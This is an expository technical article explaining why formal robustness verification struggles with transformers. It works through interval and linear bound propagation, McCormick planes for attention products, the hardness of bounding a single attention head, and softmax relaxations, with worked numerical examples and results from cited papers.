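# Why formal verification of neural networks struggles with transformer architectures

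## What a verifier proves and how it bounds a network

Formal verification of a neural network means proving mathematically that the network's output stays within stated limits for every input in some set. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only the inputs tried. A handwritten digit in MNIST, a standard collection of small images, has 784 pixels, and Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, point out that allowing just two values per pixel gives 2⁷⁸⁴ images to check. Proofs about programs go back to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short routine always stops and always returns a factorial. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, notes that proofs about neural networks follow Turing's plan of proving a small lemma for each operation and then combining the lemmas.

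This plan works poorly for the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, because verifiers compute limits on its output that are correct but usually far wider than the true ones. The proof can then fail even when the property holds. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) described transformer verification as still at a very early stage. Particular operations inside the transformer cause the problem, which is easiest to see after watching a verifier work on a much simpler network.

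### The statement to be proved

Nobody can define mathematically what it means to recognise a cat or translate English into Hindi, so verifiers work on narrower statements. A *specification* consists of a set of allowed inputs and a condition that the output must meet for all of them. For example, one specification for an aircraft collision-avoidance network requires the score for doing nothing to stay below 1,500 whenever the intruding aircraft is slow and at least 55,947 feet away, and the network's own aircraft is fast. The system chooses the action with the lowest score. For a network that labels film reviews as positive or negative, a specification might require the label to stay the same under any replacement of words with their synonyms.

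The set of allowed inputs is the *perturbation set*. With images it is often a ball, meaning all images in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of a given image by at most ε. With text it can be a list of synonyms for each word, or a ball around the word's embedding, the vector of numbers that stands for the word inside the model. An allowed input that breaks the condition is a *counterexample*.

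Most of the literature concerns one kind of specification, robustness, which requires that no input in the perturbation set change the predicted class. A classifier computes a number for each class and picks the class with the largest. Write f_c(x) for the number that the correct class c receives on input x, f_j(x) for that of a rival class j, and S for the perturbation set. The verification problem is then to find

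δ = the minimum of f_c(x) − f_j(x) over all x in S.

The difference f_c(x) − f_j(x) is the margin. If δ is positive for every rival class, no allowed input changes the label. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), the first work to verify transformers, poses the problem in this form. Its set S contains every version of a sentence in which the embeddings of a few chosen words each move by at most ε while the other words stay fixed.

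Computing δ exactly is NP-hard even for simple networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. The known exact methods can take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLUs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) reports that Reluplex, an exact solver from 2017, could take several hours on one example for a network with 300 neurons.

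So most verifiers compute a provable lower bound L on δ instead of δ itself. This number is a *certificate* that the true worst case is no worse than L. The distance between L and δ is the *gap*, and a bound with a large gap is loose.

A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Reluplex is complete because, as a last resort, it splits a ReLU into its two cases and solves each separately, a strategy that later tools developed into branch and bound. Methods that only compute L are sound but incomplete, and they scale to larger networks. In 2021 Albarghouthi estimated that complete methods could handle around a hundred thousand ReLUs and approximate methods up to a million neurons.

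Rounding can also undermine soundness. The proofs usually treat the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. Albarghouthi cites work showing that a network verified over the reals may not be robust at the level of bits. Singh and colleagues designed their verifier to allow for floating-point rounding and observed that two earlier tools did not.

If L is positive, then δ is positive and the property holds. If L is zero or negative, the result is inconclusive. The model may be fragile, or δ may be well above zero and L far below it. Liu and colleagues call the second case a false alarm. Proving that a model is fragile requires a counterexample, which a bound does not provide.

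Researchers often report a single number per input, the *certified radius*, which is the largest ε for which the verifier can prove the property. A binary search finds it by raising ε when the proof succeeds and lowering it when the proof fails. Results from Shi and colleagues show how much uncertainty a loose bound can leave. For a one-layer transformer trained on Yelp reviews, with one word perturbed, the certified radius averaged 0.483 in Euclidean distance. By trying every word in the vocabulary, they also found the nearest substitute that changed the label, at an average distance of 1.005. The true radius lies somewhere between the two figures, a range in which the model is neither proved robust nor shown to be fragile.

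### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the least compute-intensive way to get a certificate, stores a lower and an upper bound for every quantity in the network and passes these intervals through one operation at a time. When two quantities are added, it adds their lower bounds and adds their upper bounds. When a quantity is multiplied by a negative constant, it multiplies both bounds and swaps them. For a ReLU, it applies the function to each bound. Each rule yields an interval that contains every value the operation can produce, so the chain of rules is also sound.

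A small network from Singh and colleagues shows what goes wrong. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each anywhere between −1 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

a = x₁ + x₂ and b = x₁ − x₂,

y = ReLU(a) + ReLU(b).

Interval arithmetic bounds a and b within [−2, 2]. After the ReLU, each lies in [0, 2], so their sum y lies in [0, 4].

The true range of y is [0, 2]. When a and b are both positive, y equals a + b = 2x₁, which is at most 2. When only one is positive, y equals that one, which is also at most 2. y cannot reach 4 because a and b would both have to equal 2, and a = 2 requires x₂ = 1 while b = 2 requires x₂ = −1. *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification* (Zelazny, Wu et al., 2022) uses the same pair of neurons and stresses that the intervals for a and b are each exact when taken alone. The bound becomes loose at the addition because an interval doesn't record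 which input produced which value, so the addition rule has to allow for both intervals reaching their maximums at the same time.

Albarghouthi gives an even smaller example. If x lies in [0, 1], then x + (−x) is always zero, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1]. Program analysts call intervals *non-relational* because they don't track how values depend on each other.

### Linear bounds and the ReLU triangle

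The remedy is to bound each quantity by linear functions of earlier quantities and substitute numbers later. Additions and multiplications by constants are already linear, so they lose no precision. Only the ReLU needs an approximation, which depends on the bounds l and u already known for its input z.

If l ≥ 0, the ReLU changes nothing and its output is exactly z. If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0. If z can take either sign, the graph of the function has a bend in it, and the verifier replaces the graph by the smallest convex region that contains it:

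ReLU(z) ≥ 0,

ReLU(z) ≥ z,

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

These three lines form a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the standard example of a *relaxation*, a simpler set that contains every input-output pair of a nonlinear operation. It is also the smallest convex relaxation, because bending the upper edge downwards would make the shape non-convex, and cutting away anything else would leave out part of the function.

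If a verifier keeps both lower edges for each ReLU, there are 2ᵖ ways to combine the lower bounds when a later neuron adds up p ReLU outputs. Verifiers therefore usually keep a single lower line αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. Singh and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both pick whichever of 0 and 1 leaves the smaller area between the upper and lower lines, which is 1 when u is larger than |l| and 0 when it is smaller. With this choice, Zhang and colleagues obtained certified radii up to 26% larger than those from Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one.

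In the small network, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper line is z/2 + 1. Hence

y ≤ (a/2 + 1) + (b/2 + 1) = (a + b)/2 + 2.

Putting in the intervals for a and b at this point would give 4 again. Instead, replace a and b by their definitions in terms of the inputs:

(a + b)/2 + 2 = ((x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂))/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

The two occurrences of x₂ cancel, and the bound drops from 4 to 3. This technique, called *back-substitution*, is the core of CROWN (Zhang et al.) and DeepPoly (Singh et al.). *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes DeepPoly as one of the most widely used verifiers of its type.

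In a deeper network, the procedure runs backwards from the quantity of interest, one layer at a time. To bound that quantity from above, it replaces each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line and each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line. For a lower bound, it does the reverse. It then collects terms, moves back one layer, and repeats until only the inputs remain. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a ball has a closed form. If the function has coefficient vector w and the ball has radius ε around x₀, the maximum is the function's value at x₀ plus ε times a norm of w. That norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients if every input coordinate may move by ε independently, or the Euclidean length of w if the ball is Euclidean. Recent work such as *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026)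 still uses the same two steps.

Each replacement of a neuron by a line can only loosen the expression. Zelazny and colleagues explain that the procedure still helps because the verifier substitutes the numbers at an earlier layer, where it has a more exact description of the possible values, with a perfect description at the input layer.

The gain can decide whether a proof succeeds. Singh and colleagues extend the small network with a second hidden layer and two outputs, t₁ = ReLU(y) + r + 1 and t₂ = r, where r = ReLU(ReLU(a) − ReLU(b)). The specification is that t₁ always exceeds t₂, which is true because t₁ − t₂ = ReLU(y) + 1 is never below 1. Back-substitution on each output separately gives [1, 5.5] for t₁ and [0, 2] for t₂. Subtracting these ranges bounds the margin only to [−1, 5.5], so the proof fails even though the specification is true. Back-substitution on t₁ − t₂ as a single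 expression lets r cancel and gives [1, 4], which proves the specification.

The upper bound on y is still loose, at 3 when the true maximum is 2. Each upper line touches its ReLU only at the ends of the range, where z is −2 or 2, and no allowed input puts both a and b at an end. The combined line x₁ + 2 is therefore always at least 1 above y. Zelazny and colleagues call such a bound detached, and their method estimates the smallest error and subtracts it. Here, subtracting the full 1 would give the exact maximum. Two approximations can each be as tight as possible and still be loose when combined, which matters when a verifier approximates hundreds of thousands of operations.

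Zonotopes also keep track of shared inputs, by writing every quantity in terms of common unknowns, but linear bounds need little computation for the precision they give. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, CROWN takes time proportional to m²n³, and in 2018 it certified a network of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core. It also handles smooth functions such as the sigmoid, using tangents and chords in place of the triangle's edges. Linear bounds are also much tighter than intervals on transformers. On the one-layer Yelp model, Shi and colleagues' linear bounds gave an average certified radius of 0.483, while intervals gave 0.00031.

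### One transformer block, operation by operation

A transformer receives a text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a vector xᵢ. It passes the sequence through a stack of blocks with identical structure. In each block, the attention step combines information across positions, and the feed-forward step then processes each position separately.

Attention uses three learned matrices to turn each xᵢ into a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, divided by the square root of their dimension d, is the *score* sᵢⱼ. The softmax exponentiates the scores of one query and divides each result by their total, which gives *attention weights* that are positive and sum to one. The output at position i is the average of all the values under those weights. The block then adds its input back in (the residual addition)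 and applies layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale g and shift c. The feed-forward layer is a small network with one hidden layer, followed by another residual addition and normalization.

These are the steps for a single attention head, each labeled with the type of operation a verifier has to handle. "Linear" includes adding a constant.

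| Step | Formula | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Queries, keys, values | qᵢ = W_Q xᵢ, kᵢ = W_K xᵢ, vᵢ = W_V xᵢ | linear |
| Scores | sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d | nonlinear in several variables |
| Softmax | wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ) | nonlinear in several variables |
| Weighted sum | oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ | nonlinear in several variables |
| Residual addition | hᵢ = xᵢ + oᵢ | linear |
| Layer normalization | nᵢ = g · (hᵢ − mean(hᵢ)) / std(hᵢ) + c | nonlinear in several variables |
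| Feed-forward, first matrix | eᵢ = W₁ nᵢ + b₁ | linear |
| Feed-forward, activation | ReLU(eᵢ), entry by entry | nonlinear in one variable |
| Feed-forward, second matrix | zᵢ = W₂ ReLU(eᵢ) + b₂ | linear |
| Second residual addition | nᵢ + zᵢ | linear |
| Second layer normalization | as above, applied to nᵢ + zᵢ | nonlinear in several variables |

Real models run several attention heads in parallel and combine their outputs with another matrix multiplication, which is linear. Many normalize before the attention and feed-forward steps instead of after them, which changes the order of the rows but not their types.

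A verifier that uses intervals can lose precision even on the linear rows. In the residual addition, xᵢ and oᵢ both depend on the same input, as a and b did in the small network, and adding their intervals doesn't account for this.

The rows marked "several variables" are new. A feed-forward network multiplies only by fixed, learned numbers. Attention also multiplies pairs of quantities that both vary with the input, queries with keys in the scores and weights with values in the weighted sum. Shi and colleagues call this *cross-nonlinearity*. Their models have four heads with a combined width of 256, or 64 dimensions per head, so a sentence of 32 tokens takes 32 × 32 × 64 × 4 = 262,144 products per layer for the scores alone. The feed-forward layer, with 512 hidden units per position, has 16,384 ReLUs.

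Attention also makes back-substitution require more computation, because the bound for one position depends on every position in the previous layer. Shi and colleagues compared three methods on a reduced one-layer Yelp model. Full back-substitution took about 140 seconds and certified an average Euclidean radius of 0.947. Carrying the linear bounds forwards from the input throughout took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599. Carrying them forwards through attention and backwards through everything else took 26 seconds and certified 0.946. This combined method saves time, but each product and each softmax still needs its own relaxation.

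ReLU networks are easier to verify because nearly all their nonlinearity comes from functions of one variable, each made of two straight pieces. Two linear cases describe such a function exactly, and a triangle is the tightest convex shape that encloses it. A product of two varying quantities, or a division by a varying total, is curved and depends jointly on its arguments, and no finite set of linear cases describes it exactly.

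## Products of two uncertain quantities: queries with keys, weights with values

The number of attention products with two varying factors depends on the layer and on which words may change. Suppose a verifier lets one word of a sentence vary and keeps the others fixed. In the first layer, that word's query is multiplied by fixed keys at the other positions, and its key by their fixed queries, so these scores are linear in the word's embedding. Only the word's score with itself multiplies two varying vectors. The weighted sum is already nonlinear at every position, because the varying key changes the attention weights, and one of those weights multiplies the word's varying value. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, point out that one changed word therefore perturbs all positions from the second layer onwards. Every score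 in those layers is a product of two varying vectors.

### Four planes around a product

Let x lie between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y. The graph of z = xy over this box is a saddle-shaped surface, and a verifier needs a plane below it and a plane above it. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so their product can't be negative either. Multiplying out (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 and moving everything except xy to the right gives a lower plane. Each corner of the box yields one plane in this way:

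| Starting inequality | Bound on xy | With x and y in [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y | xy ≥ −x − y − 1 |
| (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y | xy ≥ x + y − 1 |
| (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y | xy ≤ x − y + 1 |
| (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y | xy ≤ −x + y + 1 |

Optimisation researchers call these the McCormick bounds, and many modern solvers rely on them, according to *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* (2015). Together, the four planes enclose the smallest convex region containing the surface over the box, as *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* (2023) notes, so no convex relaxation is tighter for a single product whose factors vary freely.

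The first lower plane is exact along the two edges where x = l_x or y = l_y. Elsewhere its error is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), which grows to the product of the widths of the two intervals at the opposite corner. With x and y in [−1, 1], the plane −x − y − 1 equals −3 at the corner (1, 1), where xy is 1, so the error is 2 × 2 = 4. The plane x + y − 1 is exact at that corner but has an error of 4 at (−1, −1).

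A verifier that used whichever lower plane is higher at each point would be off by at most a quarter of the product of the widths. If x lies a fraction s of the way across its interval and y a fraction t, the two planes' errors, in units of the product of the widths, are st and (1 − s)(1 − t). Their product, s(1 − s) · t(1 − t), is at most 1/4 × 1/4, so the smaller error is at most 1/4. It reaches 1/4 at the centre of the box, where both lower planes in the example equal −1 and xy is 0.

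Keeping both planes is impractical for the same reason as keeping both lower edges of a ReLU: a score that adds 64 products would have 2⁶⁴ combinations of lower planes. Shi and colleagues therefore keep one lower and one upper plane per product. They looked for the plane with the least volume between it and the surface, but the two lower planes tie, each with an average error of a quarter of the product of the widths, and so do the two upper planes. They simply chose one of each, and they use the same planes to bound the products of weights and values.

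A single plane can give a looser bound than interval arithmetic if the verifier immediately reduces it to a number. Over the box, −x − y − 1 has a minimum of −3, while interval multiplication gives the product's exact minimum, −1. The plane helps only if its x and y terms later cancel with other terms.

### Factors that depend on each other

The planes bound xy for every pair of values in the box. If x and y are the same variable, only pairs on the diagonal can occur, and xy is x², which lies in [0, 1]. Both upper planes become 1, the exact maximum. The lower planes become −2x − 1 and 2x − 1, which both equal −1 at x = 0, so the verifier allows x² to be as low as −1. A word's score with itself can have the same problem, because its query and its key are both linear functions of one vector.

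One remedy is to shrink the region. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026), which deals with general optimisation problems, replaces the box with a smaller polygon that has horizontal and vertical sides and still contains every reachable pair. For x = y, the squares [−1, 0]² and [0, 1]² cover the diagonal. The product is never negative on either square, so the lower bound rises from −1 to the exact value, 0.

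Dependence costs more in a full dot product. Write a query entry as m + a and a key entry as n + b, where m and n are the midpoints of their intervals and a and b are the deviations from them. Then

(m + a)(n + b) = mn + na + mb + ab.

Everything except ab is linear, so a linear bound can represent it exactly. The term ab adds an error of up to the product of the two half-widths, which is again a quarter of the product of the widths. This error is modest for small perturbations, because halving both half-widths divides it by four.

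A score in Shi and colleagues' models adds 64 such products and divides the sum by √64 = 8. At the unperturbed input, every product is at the centre of its box, so if every deviation lies in [−1, 1], the 64 errors add up to 64 and the score's bounds are off by 8 on each side. Ataei (2026) proved in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* that no choice of planes avoids this error. A plane that lies below ab must be at most −1 at the corners (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so it is at most −1 halfway between them, at the centre.

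Whether the 8 is an overestimate depends on how the deviations are constrained. If each of the 128 entries can reach its limit independently, the score can actually fall by 8. If instead the 64 query deviations form a vector of length at most 1, and so do the 64 key deviations, each entry still ranges over [−1, 1], so bounding the products one by one still allows a fall of 8. But the dot product of two vectors of length at most 1 is never below −1, so the score can fall by at most 1/8. The bound is then too large by a factor of 64, the number of dimensions.

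Bounds on a sum of products can be loose even when the variables fill a box, if the products share variables. For x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃ with every variable in [0, 1], the planes give a lower bound of 0 at the point where all three variables equal 1/2, while the best convex lower bound on the whole sum is 1/2 there. *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull* characterises the sums that avoid this looseness. *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* studies a case closer to attention's weighted sum, in which one factor of each product belongs to a group of non-negative numbers with a limited total. It describes the resulting bounds as often poor.

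The weighted sum also shows that two planes with the same average error can give different results. Take two tokens whose weights w₁ and w₂ lie between 0.25 and 0.75 and whose values v₁ and v₂ lie between 1 and 2. The output is an average of the values, so it can't exceed 2. Suppose the verifier has kept the fact that the weights sum to one. One upper plane is wv ≤ 2w + 0.25v − 0.5. Adding it up over both tokens gives

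2 + 0.25(v₁ + v₂) − 1 ≤ 2,

which is exact. The other upper plane, wv ≤ w + 0.75v − 0.75, gives

1 + 0.75(v₁ + v₂) − 1.5 ≤ 2.5.

### Choosing a plane for each product

Huang and colleagues argue that error matters at the input where the margin is smallest, rather than on average, because the proof succeeds or fails there. Nobody knows that input in advance, so they give each plane an adjustable parameter and use gradient descent to raise the certified margin. They tried two families of planes, which are easiest to compare for x and y in [−1, 1].

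The first family consists of tangent planes. The curved surface (x + y)²/2 − 1 lies below xy everywhere in the box, because the difference between them is 1 − (x² + y²)/2. It is convex, so any plane tangent to it is also a valid lower bound. If s is the value of x + y at the point of contact, the tangent plane is

s(x + y) − s²/2 − 1, with s between −2 and 2.

The curved surface has an average error of 2/3, against 1 for the best plane, but the verifier propagates only the tangent plane.

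The second family interpolates between the two lower planes in the table. Any weighted average of the two is also a valid lower bound and has the same average error. This gives

α(x + y) − 1, with α between −1 and 1.

Interpolation is always at least as good. For s between −1 and 1, the interpolated plane with α = s lies above the tangent plane by s²/2 everywhere. For s outside that range, the plane with α = 1 or α = −1 is at least as high as the tangent plane throughout the box. Shifting and rescaling extend the comparison to any box.

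The experiments agree. Huang and colleagues followed Shi and colleagues' set-up but trained their own models on Yelp and on SST, a collection of labeled sentences from film reviews. They let one word vary in each of 60 sentence-and-position pairs from Yelp and 50 from SST. The average certified radii in Euclidean distance were:

| Model | Shi and colleagues' planes | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes |
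|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 |

Interpolation raised the average in every case, but by less than 10%. On the three-layer Yelp model, it gave the largest radius for 58 of the 60 pairs. In principle it should never do worse than the fixed planes, because it can choose those planes too, but gradient descent sometimes fails to find settings as good. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 for the fixed planes.

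Liu and colleagues reached the same interpolated planes by another route. Their method, BuFFeT, starts from the higher of the two lower planes, L₁ and L₂, and writes it with a ReLU:

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

This is the tighter bound that a verifier can't afford to propagate. Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, which has a slope α between 0 and 1, turns it back into a plane:

L₁ + α(L₂ − L₁) = (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂.

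Shi and colleagues' choice corresponds to α = 0. The rewriting lets us apply methods for choosing the slope of a ReLU's lower line to products.

Liu and colleagues adapted two of them. A rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, sets α to 0 or 1 according to which end of the range of L₂ − L₁ is further from zero. If the verifier computes this range from the intervals for x and y alone, the two ends are always equally far from zero, so the rule needs a more precise range to choose between 0 and 1. An optimising version, o-BuFFeT, adjusts every α by gradient descent and stops as soon as the certified margin is positive.

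They tested both on ten models, with 140 tasks each. Eight were standard transformers with one, two, three or six layers, trained on Yelp or SST, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a compressed language model with four layers. Each task allowed one word's embedding to change, with a limit on the sum of the absolute changes to its entries. With one layer, both methods did about as well as Shi and colleagues' planes. With six, r-BuFFeT certified radii up to 1.8 times as large, and o-BuFFeT up to 3.6 times. On TinyBERT, the largest improvement was about 2.7 times. These figures don't show that BuFFeT is stronger than Huang and colleagues' method, because they are best cases and Huang and colleagues report averages. o-BuFFeT did worse than the fixed planes on one task, and r-BuFFeT on a few.

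The optimisation takes far longer. On the six-layer SST model, finding the largest certified radius took an average of 11 seconds with the fixed planes, 13 with r-BuFFeT and 974 with o-BuFFeT. For TinyBERT on SST, the times were 4, 5 and 281 seconds.

Neither method can remove the loss at the centre. For x and y in [−1, 1], the interpolated plane equals −1 where both are zero, whatever the value of α. Adjusting α only tilts the plane, making it tighter on one side of the box and looser on the other.

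### How hard a single attention head is

Ataei proved that bounding the whole attention head at once, without using planes, is also hard. He considers one head with fixed matrices and lets the token vectors vary within given sets. The task is to find the largest value of a linear function of the head's output, such as the head's direct contribution to the difference in score between two candidate next words.

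If each entry of the token vectors may vary within its own interval, so that the allowed vectors form a box, the task is NP-hard with only two tokens. One of them supplies the query and also serves as a key. The proof gives this token a constant value of 0 and the other a constant value of 1, so the output is simply the attention weight on the other token. The query token contains a vector u and the other token a vector v, with all entries between −1 and 1. The head's matrices make the query's score with itself 0 and its score with the other token

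s = uᵀQv / T,

where Q is a matrix of integers and T is the sum of their absolute values. The output is then eˢ/(eˢ + 1), which rises with s. Finding the largest output therefore means finding the largest uᵀQv. This expression is linear in each entry separately, so its maximum occurs where every entry is −1 or 1, and the number of such combinations grows exponentially.

Choosing these signs can encode the maximum cut problem, which is to divide the vertices of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Each entry of v represents a vertex, and its sign indicates the vertex's group. Each edge has two rows of Q, which compute the difference between the entries for its two endpoints, one in each order. For an edge between the groups, the differences are 2 and −2, and matching signs in u make both terms positive, so the edge contributes 4. An edge within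 a group contributes 0. The largest uᵀQv is therefore four times the maximum cut.

For example, a triangle's three edges give Q six rows with two nonzero entries each, so T = 12. Any division of the three vertices into two groups leaves at least one edge uncut, so the largest score is 8/12 and the largest output is about 0.66. An output of 0.73 would require cutting all three edges. A method that could quickly decide which outputs are possible for any such head could also quickly solve maximum cut, which is NP-hard.

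Approximate answers can be just as hard to find. Ataei rescales the construction so that the score between the two tokens ranges over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2, enough to change the ratio of their attention weights by a factor of 3 to 7. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always give an upper bound that is off by at most 1/200 of the output's range. Converting such a bound back into a score would give the maximum cut to within a factor of 1.038. Johan Håstad proved that no polynomial-time method achieves a factor below 17/16 unless P = NP. The theorem rules out a fast method that is precise on every head, but trained heads may be easier than the constructed ones.

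The difficulty disappears if the query is fixed. Each score then depends on one token only. Let sⱼ be the score of token j and hⱼ its value in the direction of interest. The output is

(Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) hⱼ) / (Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)).

The softmax-weighted average of the hⱼ, with scores sⱼ, can reach a level λ exactly when some allowed input makes Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − λ) at least zero. Each term involves a different token, so the verifier can maximise the terms separately. The sum of these maxima, H(λ), falls as λ rises, and the exact worst case is the value of λ where H(λ) = 0, which a simple search can find.

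For example, let one token have a fixed score and value of 0. The other token has either score 0 and value 1, or score 1 and value 0.6. Then

H(λ) = −λ + max(1 − λ, e(0.6 − λ)),

which is zero at λ = 0.5, the exact worst case. Combining the highest score with the highest value, which never occur together, would give 0.73.

Ataei applied this method to all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, and solved 17,280 cases at a median of 0.13 seconds each. He also compared CROWN's bounds when the query was fixed and when it varied. When every varying token could move by up to 1% of its length, the median gap was 11% of the output's range with a fixed query, and 217% with a varying query, measured against the worst input a search could find. The products of varying queries and keys don't explain all of the increase, because the scores also vary more than twice as much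 when the query moves.

Assuming a fixed query is realistic in the first layer if the perturbed words are all at other positions. In later layers the query usually varies too, because attention has already mixed the positions. When the perturbed words come from lists of allowed words, a verifier can avoid the problem for a single head by solving a separate fixed-query problem for each candidate query.

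| Query | What the tokens may do | Finding the exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Vary in boxes or ellipsoids | Polynomial time |
| Any | Take values from explicit lists | Polynomial time |
| Varying | Two tokens vary in boxes | NP-hard |
| Varying | Two tokens vary in balls around zero, with constant values | Polynomial time |
| Varying | Balls with more keys or with varying values | Open |

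The hardness proofs depend on the corners of boxes, which balls don't have. When two tokens lie in balls around zero and the values are constant, the largest score is the product of the two radii and the largest singular value of the score matrix, which is easy to compute. Ataei leaves open the cases with more keys or with values that also vary. These include longer sentences in which every word may move within a Euclidean ball around its embedding.

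## The softmax: what is lost when attention weights are bounded separately

The softmax turns the scores of one query into attention weights. Most verifiers approach this step with a *score box*, which is a lower and an upper bound on each score with no record of how the scores depend on one another. Take a query with three keys, scores that each lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and values fixed at 1, 0 and −1. The output is

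o = w₁ − w₃ = (exp(s₁) − exp(s₃)) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)).

Its true maximum over the box is 0.364, at s₁ = 0.5 and s₂ = s₃ = −0.5. A verifier's upper bound can be anywhere from 0.364 to almost 0.9, depending on how it handles the softmax.

### Exponential, sum, reciprocal, product

Shi and colleagues split the softmax into four steps. They bound each exponential, add the bounds, bound the reciprocal of the sum, and multiply the result by the given key's exponential. The exponential and the reciprocal are easy to bound because they are convex functions of one variable, so a chord bounds each from above and a tangent from below. The planes from the previous section can bound the product. Liu and colleagues still used the same steps in 2026.

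In the example, each exponential lies between 0.607 and 1.649, so the sum lies between 1.820 and 4.946. Plain interval arithmetic therefore bounds each weight between 0.607/4.946 = 0.123 and 1.649/1.820 = 0.906. The bound on the output is 0.906 − 0.123 = 0.78, more than twice the true maximum.

No scores in the box give a weight of 0.906. The numerator exp(s₁) reaches 1.649 only if s₁ = 0.5, but the sum falls to 1.820 only if s₁ = −0.5. The bound treats exp(s₁) in the numerator and exp(s₁) in the denominator as two unrelated numbers. Dividing both by exp(s₁) leaves only one place where the weight depends on each score difference:

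w₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁) + exp(s₃ − s₁)).

*Fast and precise certification of transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) uses this form in its verifier, DeepT. Each difference lies between −1 and 1, so the weight lies between 1/(1 + 2e) = 0.155 and 1/(1 + 2/e) = 0.576. Some scores in the box reach each limit, so the interval is exact. The bound on the output falls to 0.576 − 0.155 = 0.42.

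Even exact intervals don't include the constraint that the weights sum to one, so they allow all three weights to be 0.576, a total of 1.73. The problem doesn't show in the example because the middle value is 0. If we add 10 to every value, the output rises by exactly 10, so its maximum is 10.36, but the separate intervals give an upper bound of 0.576 × (11 + 10 + 9) = 17.3. Requiring the weights to sum to one lowers the bound to 10.42. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) note in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* that DeepT enforced this requirement and Shi and colleagues did not.

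The remaining excess of 0.06 arises because the first weight is largest when s₂ = −0.5, while the third is smallest when s₂ = 0.5, so both extremes cannot occur at once. The weights 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155 sum to one and each lies within its interval, but no scores in the box produce them.

### Bounding the softmax as one function

A verifier that uses linear bounds loses more precision because each approximation starts from a range that the previous one widened. In the example, the standard tangent below exp(s₂ − s₁) is the line 1 + (s₂ − s₁). At a difference of −1, this line is 0, while the exponential is 0.368. Replacing both exponentials with such lines reduces the lower bound on the denominator from 1.74 to 1 and raises the upper bound on its reciprocal from 0.576 to 1.

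Wei and colleagues postpone the linear approximation. Their first method keeps the sum of exponentials as it is wherever its convexity allows, instead of replacing it with tangents. Their second method starts from the logarithm of the weight,

log w₁ = s₁ − log(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + exp(s₃)).

The last term, log-sum-exp, is also convex. Both methods give a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on the weight. CROWN can only propagate planes, so Wei and colleagues replace each bound with its tangent plane at the centre of the score box. They make a linear approximation only once, at the end, instead of at every step.

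In the example, all three weights equal 0.333 at the centre of the box. The bounds there, and the resulting bounds on the output, are:

| Method | Lower bound on a weight at the centre | Upper bound at the centre | Bound on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact interval for each weight | 0.155 | 0.576 | 0.42 |
| Lines combined step by step | 0.227 | 0.689 | 0.89 |
| Sum of exponentials, then tangent plane | 0.245 | 0.463 | 0.47 |
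| Log-sum-exp, then tangent plane | 0.296 | 0.400 | 0.42 |
| True value | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.364 |

The step-by-step upper bound of 0.689 is higher than the weight's largest value in the box. The log-sum-exp planes give the same final number as the intervals, but they are still functions of the scores. If the scores depend on the same input, back-substitution can cancel terms that the intervals have lost.

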